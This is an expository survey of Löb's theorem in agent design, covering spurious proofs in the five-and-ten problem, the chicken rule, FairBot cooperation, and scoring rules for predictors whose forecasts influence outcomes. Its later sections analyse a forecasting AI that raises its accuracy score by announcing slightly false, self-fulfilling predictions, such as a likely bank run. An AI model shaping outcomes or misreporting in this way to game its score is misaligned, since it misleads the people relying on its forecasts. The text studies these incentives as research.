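- **X** is the statement "if A takes action 1, U pays 5, and if A does anything else, U pays at most 5". A accepts a proof of X as a proof that action 1 is best.
- **Q**, the searcher, goes through all possible proofs in order until it finds a proof of X, and returns it.

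U's code shows that action 1 is the worst choice. But suppose that X is provable. Q goes through every proof, so it eventually finds a proof of X and returns it. A checks the proof, finds it valid and takes action 1. U then returns 5, so "if A takes action 1, U returns 5" is true. "If A does anything else, U returns at most 5" is also true, because A doesn't do anything else. So if X is provable, X is true.

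This argument only traces what three programs do, so the system can carry it out formally and prove □X → X. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves X. Q therefore finds a valid proof, A takes action 1, and U returns 5, although A could have gotten 10.

The proof system hasn't proved anything false, because A does take action 1 and X is true. One reader of the post wondered whether the system was unsound, but later withdrew the comment. The argument also doesn't require A to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. It needs "if X is provable, then X" for one particular X, and the system gets that from the programs' code, not from a general assumption that whatever it proves is true.

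A more natural statement, N, is "if A takes action 2, U returns 10, and if A does anything else, U returns at most 10". N follows from U's code alone, since U never returns more than 10, and it is true whatever A does. In the terms used for forecasts, it is an ordinary claim. X, by contrast, is true only if A takes action 1, because U would return 10 for any other action. So X is equivalent in this world to "A takes action 1", even though it looks like a comparison of two actions.

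| Proof that A receives | A's action | U pays | Is N true? | Is X true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proof of N | 2 | 10 | yes | no |
| A proof of X | 1 | 5 | yes | yes |

Whether X is true depends on the searcher. With Q as the searcher, N and X are both provable and don't contradict each other. If a different searcher gave A a proof of N, A would take action 2, and the version of X that refers to that searcher would be false.

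The same argument works for actions with other payoffs. If a third action paid nothing, a searcher that looked only for a proof of "if A takes action 3, U pays 0, and if A does anything else, U pays at most 0" would find one for the same reason, and A would take action 3. As cousin_it concludes, checking that an argument is valid doesn't protect this kind of agent, because valid arguments can lead it to take any action.

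### Why the searcher succeeds

In a comment on the post, Vladimir Nesov identified two features that make Q dangerous. Q accepts only a spurious proof and passes over the natural ones, which Nesov calls "motivated skepticism", and A acts on whatever Q finds. Together, these features ensure that the spurious statement is true if it is provable, and Löb's theorem then implies that it is provable. Nesov described this as a new level of danger from AI systems that only answer questions, since such a system could persuade anyone who took it seriously to do anything.

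The example needs both features. If Q accepted a proof that some action was best, no matter which, it could return a proof of N, which is short and easy to find, and A would get 10. Accepting only a proof of X is harmless if nobody acts on the result. If A ignored Q and took action 2, X would be false, so a sound system couldn't prove it and Q would search forever.

Unlike the predictor that can name any surprising event, Q accepts any proof of X but no proof of anything else. This narrow target guarantees the self-fulfilling result because it excludes N. A broader target would make Q safer, or at least give it a chance of finding the natural proof.

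So breadth doesn't explain why a search returns self-fulfilling claims, since a broad search offers more ordinary claims to return as well as more chances to find a self-fulfilling one. In both cases, someone or something acts on the answer, and the criterion is hard for ordinary answers to meet, or impossible when the criterion is Q's rather than a demand for surprise.

Someone still has to choose X as the target, and nobody who wanted A to do well would choose it. However, cousin_it warns that a searcher not designed to find spurious proofs can still behave like Q, depending on the order in which it goes through proofs.

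### Does the problem depend on how the agent is built?

Several critics have argued that the five-and-ten problem shows only that one can write a bad agent. *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* traces the trouble to a hidden rule, "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". Suppose someone resolves to do something disastrous if they can prove that they will do it, and otherwise to have a coffee. By Löb's theorem, they do the disastrous thing. The example makes the mistake obvious, because a proof that you will do something is not a reason to do it.

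This is a good description of what happens to A, since X is equivalent to "A takes action 1". But the rule in A's code is the much more reasonable "if I can prove that an action is best, I'll take it", which turns into the bad rule only when combined with U and Q. A programmer who checked A on its own could easily miss this.

If a sound system proves that an agent will take an action, the agent will take it. But whether such a proof exists depends on how the agent would respond to it. If the agent's code made it do the opposite of whatever it proved it would do (the "chicken rule"), a sound system could not contain such a proof.

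*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* raises a more technical objection by asking how the agent could prove that a proof of P would lead it to take the 5. If the agent stops at the first proof that ranks the two bills and takes the higher-ranked one, it might find a proof favouring the 10 before it finds a proof of P. To rule this out, it would have to prove that its system never proves a contradiction, which it can't do. If the agent instead looks only for a proof of P, it can prove the step, but it is then a very odd agent that either takes the 5 or runs forever.

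The objection is right about both of these agents, and Q is a deliberately odd searcher of the second kind. But the agent in *Embedded Agency* differs from both. It takes the 5 if it finds any proof that favours the 5, ignores proofs that favour the 10, and takes the 10 if its time runs out first. If P is provable, an earlier proof favouring the 10 doesn't stop the search, and an earlier proof favouring the 5 makes the agent take the 5, just as a proof of P would, so the step is valid.

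Fallenstein calls such an agent a "meliorizer" in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop. It departs from its fallback action only if it can prove, within a time limit, that another action is better. Fallenstein argues that the five-and-ten problem can affect even realistic agents, which can seldom prove that an action is the best of all, because a meliorizer needs only to prove that one action beats its fallback and still has the problem. If its fallback is to take the 10, it can prove that taking the 10 would get it only 1, then take the 5, which makes that statement true.

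Fallenstein also describes an agent that avoids this problem, a "satisficer", which takes an action once it has proved that the action achieves a fixed goal, such as getting at least 7. It could take the 5 only after proving "if I take the 5, I get at least 7", and taking the 5 would make that false. The satisficer never has to prove anything about actions it doesn't take, so it avoids the false claims about those actions that mislead the other agents. However, it has no reason to look for anything better than its goal.

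Demski and Garrabrant had earlier published the five-and-ten example on LessWrong, in *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018). A commenter, Jozdien, asked why the argument doesn't work equally well in reverse, with the agent proving "if I take the 10, I get 10, and if I take the 5, I get 0" and so taking the 10. Demski replied that the asymmetry comes from the agent's code. Another commenter, Eigil Rischel, worked out that the agent must find a proof in favour of the 5 to take the 5, but must find no such proof to take the 10. The reverse argument would therefore have to show that no such proof exists, and for that the agent would again have to prove that its system is consistent.

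Ian Televan, also in the comments, didn't see why taking the 5 counts as a failure, since the code doesn't require the agent to pick the action with the highest payoff. Demski answered that a designer would want the agent to get the 10 rather than the 5. Someone who had never heard of spurious proofs might write such an agent by accident, and Demski recalled that something like it had once been seriously proposed. His reply answers Televan but also concedes that only some designs for agents that reason about themselves fail this way. LessWrong's *5-and-10* page agrees, and adds that the failure depends on how much the agent may deduce about itself.

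If the agent treated its own action as an unknown input and reasoned only about the outside world, it would read U's code, see that the 10 pays more, and take it. Demski accepts this, but wants a theory for agents that don't have a clear boundary between themselves and the world. A reply to *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* similarly argues that the problem isn't tied to any particular algorithm. An agent that will take the 10 still has to consider what would happen if it took the 5, and it's unclear what the agent should assume about its own reasoning in that case. The reply adds that a breakdown is "not at all inevitable".

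### Would a little uncertainty help?

No real machine can be certain what it will do, since its hardware might fail, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that this uncertainty often doesn't block the spurious proof. An agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can still go through the usual argument within that 95%. Uncertainty can also distort the agent's view of the action it rejects. Suppose it is confident that it will go left, and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Going right then looks terrible, because the agent's circuits are broken in every case where it imagines going right. An agent that always goes left for this reason has learned nothing about what is on the right.

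In the comments on *Decision Theory*, Gurkenglas proposed a more precise version, in which the agent always takes the other bill with some tiny probability ε. Suppose the agent proves that the 5 pays 5 and the 10 pays 0. It then takes the 5 with probability 1 − ε and expects 5 − 5ε. But the 10 really pays 10, so the true average is 5 + 5ε. Acting on the proof no longer makes the proved statement true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

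Garrabrant replied that this is no longer just uncertainty, because the agent sometimes actually takes the other action. That can be harmful if the other action is irreversible, such as shutting itself off. He also described a case where the problem might return. Two identical agents each choose a bill, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Even if an agent can't prove its own choice, it might prove by Löb's theorem that its twin will take the 5, which would make taking the 10 look worthless. Gurkenglas answered that the twin also has a tiny chance of doing something else, so the agent can't prove what the twin will do either.

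Demski and Garrabrant present the problem as a sign that current theories of what it means to choose are missing something. They don't expect real AI systems to fail by finding spurious proofs, or future systems to be written in formal logic. People have no trouble taking the $10. If someone who knows they will take it is asked what would happen if they took the $5, they might say that they would have to be blind. This absurd prediction is harmless because it concerns the worse option. The formal agent's equally absurd prediction does harm because it concerns the $10, which is the better option.

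## How the order of a proof search decides whether it misleads or helps

The searcher Q misled its agent by accepting a proof of one bad statement and nothing else. A more natural design is open-ended. The agent accepts any proof of the form "if I take action a, I get u, and if I do anything else, I get at most u", and then takes action a. When this agent faces the $5 and $10 bills, two statements of that form matter:

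- The natural statement is "if I take the 10, I get 10, and if I do anything else, I get at most 10".
- The spurious statement is "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I do anything else, I get at most 5".

As in the example with Q, the natural statement always has a proof. Whether the spurious one has a proof depends on what the agent would do after finding it, and that depends on the order of its search.

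### Searching one action at a time

Suppose the agent first spends a long time looking for a proof that the 5 is best, and turns to the 10 only if it finds none. Like Demski and Garrabrant's agent, it finds a spurious proof, which exists by Löb's theorem, and takes the 5. If it first looks for a proof that the 10 is best, it finds the natural proof and takes the 10.

cousin_it describes how a designer could make the searcher start with the worse action by accident. To save time, the designer might tell it to begin with the actions that probably have the shortest proofs. Suppose the world runs a long computation before it pays out the 10. The natural proof that the 10 pays 10 has to follow this computation to the end. The spurious proof can ignore it, because it shows that the agent takes the 5, which makes any claim about what the 10 would pay true. So the computation lengthens the natural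 proof while the spurious one stays about the same length, and the searcher begins with the 5.

If the long computation ended in a payment of 0 instead of 10, the agent would be right to take the 5, but it might do so because of the spurious proof. A good result therefore doesn't show that the search is working properly.

### Can a world trap an agent that searches by length?

The agent could instead go through all proofs from shortest to longest and act on the first one that qualifies. If a spurious proof exists, it would come before the natural one, so the long computation seems just as dangerous here. But *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* pointed out a gap in the usual argument that a spurious proof exists, because the agent might already have stopped at a shorter proof of something else.

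In the comments on cousin_it's post, a reader called orthonormal asked whether someone could write a world that guarantees that the spurious proof comes first. cousin_it didn't know. Another commenter, gRR, made several attempts:

1. The world itself searches for a proof of the spurious statement, up to some enormous length, before it will pay 10. Any proof that the 10 pays 10 would have to trace this whole search, so it would be very long. cousin_it replied that the agent could still find some other proof earlier.
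2. The world also looks for rival proofs. If it finds a proof that some other action pays u, it pays a different amount, so the rival proof would have proved something false. gRR concluded that no rival proof could exist. cousin_it objected that the agent's proof system can't use this argument, because it would have to assume its own soundness, and therefore its own consistency.
3. The world looks for the spurious statement before any rivals, and if it finds a proof, it pays 5 for the 5 and nothing for the 10. Löb's theorem now applies, but gRR noticed that it applies whichever agent is playing. In this world the 5 really is the better choice, so nobody has been misled.
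4. The world uses a stronger proof system than the agent's to predict the agent's choice. If it proves that the agent will take the 5, it pays nothing for the 10. This would be a real trap, since an agent that always took the 10 would get 10. cousin_it questioned one step of the argument and gave a case where it seemed to fail, and nobody answered.

Between the second and third attempts, gRR also tried to repair the consistency problem by arguing that an inconsistent system proves everything, including the missing step. cousin_it pointed out that this would make the step provable but not necessarily true. He thought the attempts lacked a central idea and that further patching would produce subtler mistakes. So nobody in the discussion proved that a world can or can't trap this agent.

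### Trying the best outcome first

*A different angle on UDT* describes a safer order, in which an agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks every action for a proof of "if I take this action, I get this outcome", and it takes the first action for which it finds one.

With the two bills, there is a proof that taking the 10 yields 10, so the search stops at the outcome 10 at the latest. The agent then takes the action described in the proof it found. If the proof system is sound, the agent gets the outcome stated in that proof, so even acting on a spurious proof found first would yield at least 10. The search never reaches the proof that taking the 5 yields 5, or any spurious proof that taking the 5 yields 0.

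This agent is much like Fallenstein's satisficer, except that it starts with the best outcome as its goal and lowers the goal until it can prove that some action achieves it. Neither agent acts on claims about the actions it rejects.

To move down the list, the agent has to know that no proof exists for the outcome above, but without a limit, a search for a nonexistent proof would never end. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) therefore gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program will ever stop. The agent can learn whether a certain proof exists by using the oracle to check whether a program that searches for it would stop. No computer can do this for every program. A real agent would have to limit the length of the proofs it searches, and could miss the natural proof if the limit were too short.

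The method also protects only an agent that acts on its own search. *A different angle on UDT* describes a program that always picks Low from the options Hi, Med and Low, which pay 3, 2 and 1. Suppose an adviser uses the best-first search to work out what this program should have picked. Because the program never picks Med, the adviser can prove "if it picks Med, it gets 3", and can prove the same statement about Hi. The adviser recommends whichever of the two it checks first. For the same reason, the adviser may give bad advice to a proof-searching agent if the adviser's own proof system is strong enough to prove what that agent will do.

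The order in which an agent tries possible payoffs also matters when it compares actions. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies an agent with a halting oracle. For each action, it tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

Suppose this agent tries 0 as the first possible payoff for taking the 10, and 5 as the first for taking the 5. If it is provable that the agent won't take the 10, then "if I take the 10, I get 0" is also provable. The agent then records 0 for the 10 and 5 for the 5, and takes the 5. So if it is provable that the agent won't take the 10, the agent won't take the 10. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that the agent won't take the 10, and the agent takes the 5.

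Now suppose the agent first tries an absurdly high payoff, such as a million dollars, for both bills. If there were a proof that it won't take the 10, it would record a million for the 10 and then take it, contradicting the proof. That is impossible if the system is sound, so no such proof exists, and the agent compares the true payoffs. Benson-Tilsen proves that the only orders that guarantee the best result, whatever the payoffs turn out to be, are those in which the first payoff tried for every action is at least as high as any possible payoff.

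The harmful argument also requires the agent to know its own search order. Without that knowledge, the agent can't infer from "there is a proof that the 10 pays 0" that this is the proof it will find. Benson-Tilsen concludes that such self-knowledge is dangerous for a proof searcher.

### The chicken rule

Trying an absurdly high payoff first has the same effect as a rule that Vladimir Nesov worked out in 2011: if you prove that you won't take an action, take it immediately. This is the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". cousin_it (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, builds an agent around it:

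1. If the system proves that the agent won't take some action, the agent takes that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, the agent finds a payoff that the system proves would follow from it. If there is none for some action, the agent gives up.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff.

Suppose the system proves that taking the 10 pays 0. It also proves, from the world's code, that taking the 10 pays 10. Together, these prove that the agent won't take the 10, so in step 1 the agent takes it, and the system has proved something false. A sound system can't do this, so the agent finds only the natural payoffs. cousin_it's own example is Newcomb's problem, which the two-box game in Naito and Shirado's experiment is based on. The second box holds $1,000,000 if the agent takes only that box, and the agent does so.

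The agent never carries out step 1, but including it ensures that the system can't prove that the agent won't take a given action. Unlike the length-limited agents, this one doesn't need anyone to choose a limit. However, it does need a halting oracle, a sound proof system and a world in which every action has a provable payoff. The last condition often fails in games between players who aren't identical.

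Benson-Tilsen has other misgivings about the rule. The agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself, and it might not keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that reason with probabilities. In the obvious version, the agent takes any action that has probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the action's probability to something infinitely small.

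*Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* argues that spurious proofs can get around the rule. Imagine an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it. Someone proves from brain scans that it will picture the 5, without first proving what it will choose. If it took the 10, it would picture the 10 first, which contradicts the scans. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, including any payoff for the 10.

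This objection fails against the agent with a halting oracle. The same contradiction also proves that the agent won't take the 10, so the chicken rule would make the agent take it. The objection is stronger against an agent with a limited search, which might find the false payoff before it finds the proof that triggers the rule. More broadly, the post complains that the chicken rule prevents one kind of contradiction without explaining how an agent should reason about actions it won't take. This complaint is fair, and it also applies to best-first search.

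### Threatening to do the impossible

*Threatening to do the impossible* (2023) presents a chicken rule that needs no oracle. (Its author learned afterwards that the basic idea already existed.) For each action, the agent searches proofs in order of length for one that gives the action's payoff. If it first finds a proof that it won't take the action, it takes the action immediately.

Suppose the shortest proof of any payoff for the 10 has n characters. If the system is consistent, it has no shorter proof that the agent won't take the 10. The agent would find such a proof first and take the 10, and the system could prove this by following the agent's finite computation, which would contradict the first proof. So this version assumes only that the system is consistent, whereas the version with an oracle assumes that it is sound. This version still needs every action to have a provable payoff.

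The guarantee is also weaker. It rules out false payoffs that the agent reaches by first proving that it won't take the action, but the post concedes that "spurious" is too vague to say that the problem is solved. To be safer, the agent could keep searching after it finds a payoff, for example through proofs up to 100 characters longer, although every extra character slows the search. The longer search would help with the agent that pictures its choice, because the contradiction that yields a false payoff also yields a proof of about the same length that "I won't take the 10".

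The post jokingly recommends the rule to people as well, which reveals another drawback. Someone who follows it and concludes "I would never scream as loud as possible in public right now" has to start screaming. The rule's threat is harmless only if the person's reasoning is reliable, so the post advises people to list acceptable options first.

### Two programs that cooperate because they can prove it

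All these designs try to keep a statement from becoming provable merely because the agent would act on the proof, but sometimes a designer wants a statement to become provable this way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so the usual prediction is that both defect.

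Now suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then even an extra comment in its opponent's code would make it defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects.

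When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look self-consistent, like the two forecasts for the fundraising drive. But a proof that they both cooperate would make them both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The argument works even if the two programs have different code. Let F be "the first FairBot cooperates" and G be "the second FairBot cooperates":

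1. □F → G and □G → F. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other does.
2. □(F and G) → (□F and □G). A proof of both statements contains a proof of each.
3. □(F and G) → (F and G). This combines lines 1 and 2.
4. F and G. This follows from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, the cousin_it mentioned earlier in connection with the spurious proofs. If FairBot's proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit it, because it cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it. It is arguably too generous, since it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could get 3 by defecting. A variant called PrudentBot also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but not with the program that cooperates with everyone.

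A real program can't search forever, so Critch considers a FairBot that looks only at proofs of up to k characters. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for this case. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose the proof system proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold, provided f(k) grows fast enough to leave room for writing k down in the proof. For ordinary proof systems, it is enough that f(k) grows faster than the number of digits in k. FairBot's limit of k characters grows much faster than that.

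Two FairBots with a large enough search limit cooperate, while two with a tiny limit find no proof and defect. Their cooperation is self-fulfilling in the narrow sense, because it happens only when they find the proof and act on it. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and none at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument. Most expected the searches to end without finding a proof.

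Search order mattered a great deal for the agent with the two bills, but it doesn't affect whether FairBots cooperate. Each FairBot looks for a proof of a single statement, so it can't stop early at a proof of something else. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) points out that order does affect how long the search takes. The time for an alphabetical search grows exponentially with the length of the proof, but if the right proof came first on the list, both programs would cooperate in a fraction of a second.

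A little randomness doesn't stop these programs from cooperating either, though it blocked the spurious proof when an agent sometimes took the other bill. Critch and colleagues describe programs that look for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and then cooperate with probability q. Acting on the proof still makes the proved statement true. If q is 0.95, they both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

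### What separates the wanted proofs from the harmful ones

Löb's theorem works equally well for bad outcomes. Critch and colleagues compare FairBot with three other programs. With a large enough proof limit, each produces the following result against a copy of itself:

| The program looks for a proof of | If it finds one | If it doesn't | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My opponent cooperates" (FairBot) | it cooperates | it defects | both cooperate |
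| "My opponent defects" | it defects | it cooperates | both defect |
| "If I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" | it cooperates | it defects | both cooperate |
| "If I cooperate, my opponent defects" | it defects | it cooperates | both defect |

The program in the second row cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and the proof it finds makes both players defect. This happens even though its default of cooperating makes it seem more lenient than FairBot. The proof isn't spurious, and each program predicts its opponent correctly. The result is bad only because the statement they make true leaves both with 1 instead of 2.

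The last two rows show that it also matters whether the conditional statement concerns the action an agent takes or one it rejects. The program in the third row cooperates, which makes "I cooperate" true, so a sound system could have proved the conditional only if the opponent cooperates as well. The program in the fourth row defects, which makes "I cooperate" false and the conditional true whatever the opponent does. Similarly, an agent that proves it would get nothing by taking the 10, and so takes the 5, makes its conditional true by rejecting the 10.

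Who gains also matters. Two FairBots each get 2 instead of 1, whereas the agent that takes the $5 ends up $5 worse off and nobody benefits. But the players can also gain at someone else's expense. If the FairBots set prices for rival shops, and "cooperating" means keeping prices high, their customers pay more.

Barasz and colleagues warn that their theorems don't show that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice, because the programs need perfectly reliable access to each other's code and perhaps impossibly long computations. Critch and colleagues are more willing to apply the idea to human institutions. They imagine two organisations that inspect each other's rules and culture and then sign a non-binding statement predicting that they will cooperate. The statement comes true if each organisation is disposed to cooperate once it knows that the other will. If each is instead disposed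 to defect once it can confidently predict defection, greater openness could lead both to defect. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that organisations should adopt FairBot's policy before opening their inner workings to each other.

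## Predictors that are scored on accuracy and can influence the outcome

A single outcome can't show whether a forecast was right, since a 30% chance of rain is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one. Whoever trains or pays a predictor therefore needs a score that rewards accurate probabilities on average. Such scores work well for the weather, but they fail when the forecast can change the outcome, because the predictor can then raise its score by making the event easier to predict.

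### Why honesty pays when a forecast has no influence

One common choice is the quadratic score. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

score = 1 − 2 × (forecast − outcome)²

A forecaster who announces 1 scores 1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.5 either way.

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3 and the forecaster knows it. Announcing 0.3 scores 0.02 on a wet day and 0.82 on a dry one, which averages 0.58. Announcing 0.5 averages 0.5, and announcing 0 averages only 0.4. In general, if the forecast is p and the true probability is q:

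average score = 1 − 2(p − q)² − 2q(1 − q)

(p − q)² measures the error in the forecast, and q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is. The second term is largest when q is 0.5 and is zero when q is 0 or 1. A weather forecaster can't change q, so they can only do better by bringing p closer to q. The honest forecast therefore scores best, which makes the quadratic score strictly proper.

Another strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) recounts Leonard Savage's 1971 result on what all proper rules have in common, and warns that these rules assume a forecaster who cares only about the average score. A forecaster who dislikes risk may prefer to announce 0.5 and take the guaranteed payment.

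Savage showed that each proper rule corresponds to a convex function of the forecaster's belief, so a plot of an honest forecaster's average score against the probability of the event never has a hump in the middle. For the quadratic score, the curve is lowest at 0.5 and highest at 0 and 1. Honest forecasters therefore score better on sunrises than on coin tosses, but this is harmless in weather forecasting because they can't influence the weather.

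### A newspaper predicts a bank run

Now suppose the outcome depends on the forecast. Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues give an example in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The reaction function is:

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

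The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so these three forecasts are accurate. The table gives the average quadratic score for each, and for three inaccurate forecasts.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance of a run | Error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.838 |
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.052 | 0.844 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | none | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | none | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | none | 0.82 |
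| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 | 0.892 |

Among the accurate forecasts, the two extreme ones score equally well, and 0.6 scores much lower because it leaves the outcome hard to predict. But the highest-scoring forecast, "a run is certain", is not accurate. Compared with announcing 0.9, it loses about 0.006 for its error and gains about 0.078 because it makes the run more predictable.

A report is performatively optimal if it scores best when we count its own effect on the outcome. Here that report is 1, so a search for the highest average score would return an answer that shapes the outcome and is only nearly true. If the chance of a run would have been 10% without a forecast, the answer is also self-fulfilling in the narrow sense. Its error would be hard to notice, since about 95 of every 100 banks that received this forecast would suffer the predicted run.

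The AI predicts a run because its most alarming forecast leaves a 0.054 chance that no run happens, while its most reassuring forecasts leave about a 0.08 chance that one does. The score itself doesn't favour bank runs, so if depositors were slightly easier to reassure than to frighten, the best report would be that the bank is safe.

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who reports a probability of 1 and is wrong scores minus infinity, so the best report is below 1, at about 0.97. That report still makes a run on the bank about 94% likely.

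### A single accurate forecast does not guarantee honesty

Using predictors only where there is a single accurate forecast would not solve this problem. In the restaurant example described earlier, the chance of surviving the year is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, where p is the forecast. Only a forecast of 0.4 is accurate, and its average quadratic score is 0.52. If the predictor instead announces that the restaurant has no chance, customers stay away and its real chance falls to 0.2, half of what it would be under the accurate forecast. This false forecast scores 0.6 on average, the highest of any forecast.

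The distortion is smaller when the forecast influences the public less. If f(p) = 0.3 + 0.25p, the accurate forecast is still 0.4, but the report that scores best is 0.35, which gives the restaurant a chance of 0.3875.

The best report differs from the accurate one because a predictor at a fixed point can always improve its score by moving its forecast slightly in the right direction. The penalty depends on the square of the error, so it is tiny for a small enough move, while the event becomes more predictable roughly in proportion to the move. The predictor gains by exaggerating away from 0.5 when the public goes along with the forecast, and by hedging towards 0.5 when the public reacts against it, because hedging then pushes the event's probability away from 0.5.

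The move gains nothing in two cases, when the public doesn't respond to small changes at that point and when the fixed point lies exactly at the lowest point of the score curve. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that these cases almost never occur. If we draw a smooth reaction function at random from a broad class, the probability is zero that a best report strictly between 0 and 1 is accurate. The result doesn't cover reports of exactly 0 or 1. For example, if announcing that a run is certain made it certain, the report would be accurate and get a perfect score.

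Changing to another proper rule doesn't solve the problem. If the public followed every forecast exactly, every forecast would be accurate, but a strictly proper rule would still score some higher than others. If the public's response were slightly weaker, only one forecast would remain accurate, and it could be one that the rule scores poorly. A forecast that the rule scores highly would then be slightly wrong, but it would still score higher than the accurate one, because the small error would lower its score by less than its original lead. Oesterheld and colleagues use this argument to show that every strictly proper rule fails for some reaction function with a single fixed point.

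The report with the highest score can even be at the opposite end of the range from the accurate one. Suppose a forecast of p makes the event's probability f(p), where f(p) = 0.024 + 0.97p for forecasts up to 0.8 and f(p) = 0.8 for anything higher. Only 0.8 is accurate, and it has a quadratic score of 0.68. A forecast of 0 makes the event 2.4% likely and scores 0.952. As with Armstrong's perverse donor, the reaction function runs almost parallel to the diagonal, so forecasts far from the fixed point are still nearly accurate.

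### How large the error can be

The error depends on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. Let L be the steepest slope of the reaction function, so that moving the forecast by one percentage point moves the event's probability by at most L points. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under the quadratic score, the error of the best report is at most L times the report's distance from 0.5, so it never exceeds L/2. Under the logarithmic score, the limit is about 0.22L. If L is 0.25, the best report can be wrong by up to 12.5 percentage points under the quadratic score and about 5.6 under the logarithmic score.

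This is reassuring for forecasts that hardly anyone acts on, since the quadratic score can reward an error of at most one percentage point if L is 0.02. It is less reassuring when people trust the forecaster. In Oesterheld and colleagues' calculations with straight-line reaction functions, errors reached the theoretical limit for every slope they tried up to 0.5. Above 0.5, the largest errors shrank, but only because a public that follows the forecast closely makes almost any forecast nearly true.

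For events with two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as desired by choosing a different proper scoring rule. The slope of the honest-score curve determines how much the predictor gains by shifting the outcome, which creates the incentive to misreport. The penalty for misreporting depends on how sharply the curve bends. The designer therefore needs a curve that bends sharply relative to its slope everywhere. An exponential curve proportional to e^(Kp) does this and limits the error to L/K.

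If L is 0.5 and the designer will accept an error of one percentage point, K must be 50. A small misreport is then penalized about 150 times as heavily when the event's true probability is 0.6 as when it is 0.5, and about 4,000 times as heavily when it is two-thirds. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a human forecaster would have to be offered millions of dollars for some questions and a few cents for others, and that an AI trained this way might become much worse at predicting the low-stakes probabilities. They also prove that any rule that guarantees a small error must have stakes that vary exponentially.

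Even this rule doesn't make the predictor indifferent between accurate forecasts. The exponential curve rises throughout the range from 0 to 1, so the predictor favours the fixed point with the highest probability, which for the bank means a run. Under a mirror-image rule, it would favour the lowest fixed point and the bank would stay open. The designer can therefore steer the predictor towards the better outcome, but only by knowing in advance which outcome is better, and the predictor then has a goal besides accuracy.

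With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The honest score is like the height of a landscape above the possible forecasts. With two outcomes, the forecasts lie along a line, so the predictor can only misreport uphill or downhill, and the designer can penalize both heavily. With three outcomes, the predictor can also misreport sideways, along a contour of equal height. The slope hardly changes along a short stretch of contour, so a sideways error lowers the score only slightly. If the public responds to sideways errors by moving the outcome uphill, the predictor scores higher by misreporting. Oesterheld and colleagues construct such a public for every proper rule. When influence is weak, the unavoidable error is roughly proportional to L.

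To see how large errors might be in more typical cases, they also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes. Each run used a randomly chosen linear reaction function and searched for the report with the highest quadratic score. Of 1,000 runs, they stopped 52 that took longer than two minutes, leaving 948. The average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, which is about the effect of moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The best report's average distance from the fixed point was 0.152.

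Half of the runs had an error below 0.076, so a minority of runs with large errors raised the average. The error depended somewhat more on where the accurate forecast lay than on how strong the influence was, and it tended to be larger when that forecast was far from giving all five outcomes equal chances. The simulation shows that large errors don't require a specially constructed public. But the random functions gave the predictor a lot of influence, with an average strength of about 0.56, slightly more than the restaurant's 0.5, and the simulation doesn't show how often real forecasters have that much.

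All of these results assume a predictor that accounts for its own effect on the outcome. A predictor that treats outcomes as given and adjusts its report to match them has no incentive to leave a fixed point once it reaches one.

### Paying for honesty with audits

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the scoring problem, such as a bank asking to see the notes of a forecaster it suspects of lying. An event has probability p before the forecast, and the expert announces a probability that may differ from p. The larger the difference, the more likely the expert is to fail an audit and lose money.

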